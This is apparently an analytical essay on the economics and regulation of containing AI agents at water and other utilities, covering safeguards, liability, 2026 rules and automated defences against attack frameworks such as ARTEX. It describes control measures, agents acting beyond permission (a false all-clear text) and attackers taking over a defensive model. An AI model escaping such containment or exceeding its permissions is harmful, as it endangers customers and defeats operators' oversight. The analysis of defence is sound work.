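Human review makes up less than a fifth of the $250,000. Some losses don't appear in the accounts, such as the top 0.7 metres of a storage tank that an agent is not allowed to fill. But the utility would need some of these safeguards anyway, such as separate backups and protected logs, because they also help against human intruders. Charging their full cost to the agents therefore overstates the cost of containment.

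A small utility would pay nearly as much as a large one for duplicate systems, connections to old equipment and practice, which together cost $116,000. Agents would save a utility a tenth of the size $60,000 before containment. Even if the other containment costs shrank in proportion, containment would turn that saving into a loss of about $69,000 a year. A utility that small should probably do without agents or give them only tasks that need few safeguards.

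### Evidence of savings

Most published figures on what agents save utilities are projections. ANI's *Agentic AI Cuts Utility Costs 50%, Boosts Satisfaction* (2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that large-scale adoption can cut a utility's customer service costs by 30–50%. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The individual savings in the estimate are more modest than the total. Billing and payments make up 40–50% of calls, and McKinsey thinks agents can reduce these calls by 20–50%. That would cut total calls by 8% (0.4 × 0.2) to 25% (0.5 × 0.5). The rest of the saving has to come from other changes, such as halving calls about outages and making front-line staff 20–25% more productive. A fall in calls could also mean that some customers gave up on the chatbot and didn't call.

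Speeding up one task does not always improve an organisation's results. Suppose a water utility's agent writes a work order in one minute instead of ten. With 200 fault reports a day, this saves 30 hours of clerks' time, or 20 hours if each draft needs three minutes of review. But if crews can complete only 60 repairs a day, customers get no more repairs than before. The utility saves money only if it employs fewer clerks or gives them other useful work. It should therefore measure the cost per repair and the hours customers spend without water, as well as the time per draft.

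General business surveys often measure adoption of agents rather than benefits such as savings. For example, National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 23% of companies were using agents. Deloitte expected 74% to use them at least moderately within two years.

### A calculation with a rare, expensive failure

Suppose a major failure, such as a district losing its water for several days, has a yearly probability of 2% and costs $40 million without containment. With containment, the probability is 0.5% and the cost is $5 million. The average yearly value of the agents is then:

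net value = yearly saving − (probability of a major failure × its cost)

| Choice | Yearly saving | Expected yearly loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agents without containment | $600,000 | $800,000 | −$200,000 |
| Agents with containment | $350,000 | $25,000 | $325,000 |

Containment makes the agents worth having, even though it reduces the utility's savings from them by $250,000 in an ordinary year.

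Uncontained agents become the better choice if their yearly probability of a major failure is below about 0.69%, or one failure in about 145 years, because ($600,000 − $325,000) ÷ $40 million = 0.0069. To show from experience, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is this low, the utility would need about 436 years without a major failure. A hundred similar utilities could reach that total in less than five years by pooling their records, but only if their agents stayed the same throughout.

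In this example, limiting the damage from failures helps more than making them less likely. If containment reduced only the cost of a failure, to $5 million, the agents would be worth $250,000 a year. If it reduced only the probability of a failure, to 0.5%, they would be worth $150,000.

Experience can mislead managers about whether to pay for containment. If the probability of a major failure is 2% a year, the utility has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. Skipping containment leaves the utility $250,000 better off in each year without a major failure, so the decision to skip it will probably seem correct for a decade.

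### When customers bear the losses

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a utility does not pay for all the harm it causes. When the water stops, restaurants close, a hospital moves its patients and parents miss work. If the operator bears only a fifth of the losses, the figures change:

| Choice | Operator's net value | Expected loss to others | Net value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
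| Without containment | $440,000 | $640,000 | −$200,000 |
| With containment | $345,000 | $20,000 | $325,000 |

The operator now gains $95,000 a year by skipping containment, but its customers' and neighbours' expected losses rise by $620,000. Managers could choose this without being reckless, because it leaves the operator better off financially.

This gap matters widely because private companies run much infrastructure. A CIA official puts the share at 80% in the United States (Jamison, 2026, *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity*). Public ownership does not necessarily close the gap, because a city water department's budget may also leave out residents' losses.

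Liability can change the operator's choice by making the operator pay for more of the harm. In this example, the operator would choose containment voluntarily if it bore more than about 32% of the losses. But a utility with $10 million in assets cannot pay for $40 million of harm. Many US utilities also limit their liability for interrupted service, and courts often refuse compensation when the only harm is lost business. Someone who sues must also show what the agent did, which is difficult if the operator kept poor logs.

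Insurance gives operators a financial reason to adopt containment only if the premium reflects both their safeguards and the harm to others. Cover for the operator's own fifth of the losses would cost at least $160,000 a year without containment and $5,000 with it. The $155,000 saving is less than the $250,000 that containment costs. If the law required cover for everyone's losses, the saving would be $775,000 and containment would pay for itself. However, insurers cannot easily estimate the probability of failure either. If many of their customers use the same model, one flaw could cause dozens of claims in the same week, so insurers may exclude or cap such losses.

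A regulator can require containment before anyone suffers harm. If it also sets water prices, it could let the utility recover slightly more than $95,000 of the yearly cost from customers. Containment would then be the better choice for the operator, and customers would pay far less than the $620,000 in expected losses that they and their neighbours would avoid. The regulator would still have to check that the safeguards exist, since the utility could collect the money and leave the agents uncontained.

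### Binding rules in 2026

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks and design it for logging, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

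These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. An agent that only drafts work orders would probably not count as one.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Officials consider it one of the first efforts of its kind in the United States, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order does not require any safeguards, and the commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

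In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. They want details of each AI system, including how much human oversight it has. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office knows utilities have used AI in their operations, but that the extent is not public. The petition creates no duties unless the regulator acts on it.

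General cyber security rules also apply to agents, even though the rules don't mention agents by name. Mandatory standards for the North American power grid restrict who can access important control systems and how operators may change them. In the United Kingdom, operators of essential services must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to their networks and information systems, including the risk from any agent that can reach those systems.

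Since March 2026, Australia's Information Security Manual has called for boards or executive committees to ensure that AI is secure, controllable and under human supervision, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. The manual does not by itself bind private water companies, but other laws or contracts can require them to follow it.

### How voluntary advice gains legal weight

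Requirements for one group can become a benchmark for another. CISA's directives bind US federal civilian agencies, but a CISA official described them as signals for everyone else, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). In November 2026, for example, CISA pointed critical infrastructure organisations to its binding directive on security updates. A utility may ignore the directive, but it might have to explain that decision after an attack.

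Courts can use voluntary guidance in the same way. Under negligence law, which all five countries have in some form, an operator can be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Suppose an agent texts a false all-clear to customers whose water is unsafe, and some of them fall ill. Their lawyer could show that ASD's ACSC and its partners had recommended human approval for high-impact actions. The utility would then have to explain why it let the agent send the message without that approval. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the guidance to help establish such duties of care, but this is a prediction rather than a court ruling.

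A well-known American legal test resembles the expected-loss calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Containment costs the water utility $250,000 a year and reduces everyone's expected losses by $775,000, so skipping it would fail the test. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, and each side would dispute the probabilities, but the test includes harm to others, which the operator's own accounts leave out.

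The utility may be liable for lacking such safeguards even though few of its peers have them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs.

The guidance makes more than 100 recommendations, so almost every operator will have departed from some of them. A written record of its reasons for each departure would help the water utility show that it considered the risk. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors recommend that policies define who is legally accountable for each agent and who owns its risks. At the utility, this could stop the maintenance manager and the IT department from each assuming that the other had approved letting the agent text customers.

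### Benefits lost by keeping to low-risk tasks

The advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks rules out much of the value that McKinsey projects. McKinsey recommends starting with billing, payments and outages, but billing records are sensitive and a false outage notice can mislead thousands of people. A utility that followed the low-risk advice literally would have to leave all three to staff or conventional software.

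Supporters of the advice can reply that the projected gains are unproven, and that waiting a year costs at most a year's savings, which in the invented example would be $325,000 for a utility with good containment. But the cost rises with each year of waiting, and the utility learns little about agents by not using them.

CISA's announcement, as quoted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, uses the softer wording of the guidance's conclusion and tells organisations to "begin with" low-risk uses. This is better advice, because containment can lower the risk of a task. An agent that can explain a bill but cannot change an account or disconnect a customer is much less dangerous than one that can do all three. The criticism is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban on riskier work, but not against starting with tasks where mistakes do little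 harm.

### Too much advice for a small utility

If each of 100 recommendations took two working days to assess and apply, one person would need most of a year to finish. A small water company may have only one or two people for all its IT. It could spend months on documents without removing the agent's permission to delete the customer database.

A small utility can leave many of the recommendations to its vendor and avoid others by choosing a simple agent. If the agent only saves drafts in one folder, for example, the utility doesn't need to have several agents agree on each action or to use a system that scores their trustworthiness.

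The criticism still applies because ASD's ACSC and its partners do not rank their recommendations by importance. A small utility could set its own priorities. It could first remove every permission that would let the agent cause serious harm, which may take only an afternoon. It could then keep a copy of its data where the agent cannot reach it, and make sure someone on every shift knows how to switch the agent off.

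### Whether voluntary advice is strong enough

The best argument for binding rules is that the operator who gains $95,000 a year by skipping containment has no financial reason to follow voluntary advice. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may persuade some operators, but those who expect to escape both are the least likely to comply.

The main argument against a binding list of safeguards is that nobody has measured how well most of them work with agents at a utility. A binding list could force operators to spend money on measures that turn out to be useless, and legislators might take years to correct it. Agencies can revise guidance within months, while the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months before they took effect.

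Compulsory reporting, as in New York, is a sensible first step because it can provide some of the missing evidence. It would help more if utilities also had to report failures and near misses in a common format, since no single utility sees enough of them to estimate a rate. But reporting does not restrict what an agent can do, and for a few limits the case for a binding rule is already strong. For example, preventing an agent from changing a plant's safety system costs little, and allowing such changes could cause enormous harm.

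### Attackers who use agents

Some critics object that cautious adoption is too risky for defenders when attackers use agents freely. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses language models to automate stages of a cyber attack. The agency said it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk notes that CISA did not give a number.

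The main advantage for attackers is speed. The FBI warned on 13 November about one of these frameworks, ARTEX. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that in some incidents, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The security vendor Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. An Elastic executive quoted by MeriTalk concludes that human-only processes are too slow, but his company sells automated defences.

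Human approval can take longer than the attack. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists human approval chains among the hardest gaps for defenders to close. Its draft paper draws partly on a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered such attacks.

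However, CISA says that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Its advice is therefore mostly conventional: connecting fewer systems to the internet, fixing serious flaws quickly, using phishing-resistant logins, limiting permissions and dividing networks. These measures work at any hour and do not require defenders to match the attacker's speed. The Australian government likewise told its agencies that they do not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

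Roth goes further and recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every service, connection and long-lived password that people do not need. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets, but agents now let them study lesser ones closely with little effort. An obscure water company with a forgotten website can no longer count on being ignored. For such a company, switching off the website would be safer and cheaper than buying an agent to guard it.

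Basic measures will not stop every intruder, and they cannot remove one who is already inside. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may develop a way to exploit a new flaw within hours and combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. The utility still needs to respond quickly to the intrusions it fails to prevent.

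### Defensive actions that are quick and reversible

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. In May, it had recommended limiting autonomous actions in cyber defence to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It also wanted people to approve high-impact actions, as well as destructive or irreversible changes during recovery.

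Some useful actions meet all three conditions. The utility could sort its responses like this:

| Action | How staff undo it | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs and rank the alert | Nothing to undo | A little storage and staff time | Software |
| Redirect a suspicious connection to a decoy | Remove the redirection | A genuine request goes unanswered for a few minutes | Software |
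| Suspend an office account or disconnect an office computer | Reactivate or reconnect it | An employee cannot work in the meantime | Software, up to an hourly limit |
| Disconnect the office network from the plant | Reconnect after checks | Office staff lose current plant data | Software, if the plant has practised running alone; otherwise the shift manager |
| Suspend a control-room account | Reactivate it, though the process may have changed | An operator may lose control of a pump or valve | Shift manager |
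| Wipe and rebuild a server | Restore a backup, if a good one exists | The utility may lose data and evidence | Incident manager |

Suspending an office account, for example, is fast and causes little disruption. If the software wrongly suspends two accounts a week and each takes staff 15 minutes to restore, they spend 26 hours a year on this work. Waiting an hour for a manager's approval would avoid this work but give an intruder time to use the account.

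An attacker could also use the automatic response against the utility by faking suspicious logins, which might get every dispatcher's account suspended during a storm. A limit of five suspensions an hour would contain the damage, and the software should alert a person when it reaches that limit. Control-room accounts need separate treatment because suspending one can be as dangerous as an intrusion.

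Decoys can also expose a straying agent, and they rarely cause false alarms. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's national cyber security centre expects current attack frameworks to trigger decoys because the frameworks favour speed over stealth. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that defenders will have to change their decoys as the frameworks change. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* recommends designing decoys for autonomous attackers, and says these decoys could reveal how malicious agents behave in practice.

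Most of these quick actions do not require an AI agent. A fixed rule can suspend an account as soon as someone uses a decoy password. Agents are more useful for reading and connecting large numbers of alerts, which is slow work for people. In Elastic's research, two-thirds of security operations centres lost a full day each week combining data from separate tools. An agent could do this work with read-only access and leave the preapproved responses to conventional software.

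Even a defensive agent with read-only access needs limits. In one of the Australian directorate's examples, a security team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to look for ways an attacker could move through the organisation's systems. This fits poorly with the May guidance, which says organisations should never give agents broad access. An attacker who took over the model would find a list of routes into the most valuable systems. The utility could reduce this danger by giving the model a copy of the network plans without working passwords and deleting its findings from the sandbox after each exercise.

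US intelligence officials face the same conflict on a larger scale. One agency wants systems that can respond to malicious activity within microseconds. The chief information officer of another warned that a mistake by one autonomous system could affect all of the roughly 600 organisations connected to a single classified network. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* reports that he wants clear limits on what such systems may do. A utility that shares a security service with its neighbours has a smaller version of this problem. It could let the service disconnect computers at one utility at a time, but require a person's approval before the service acts on all the utilities.
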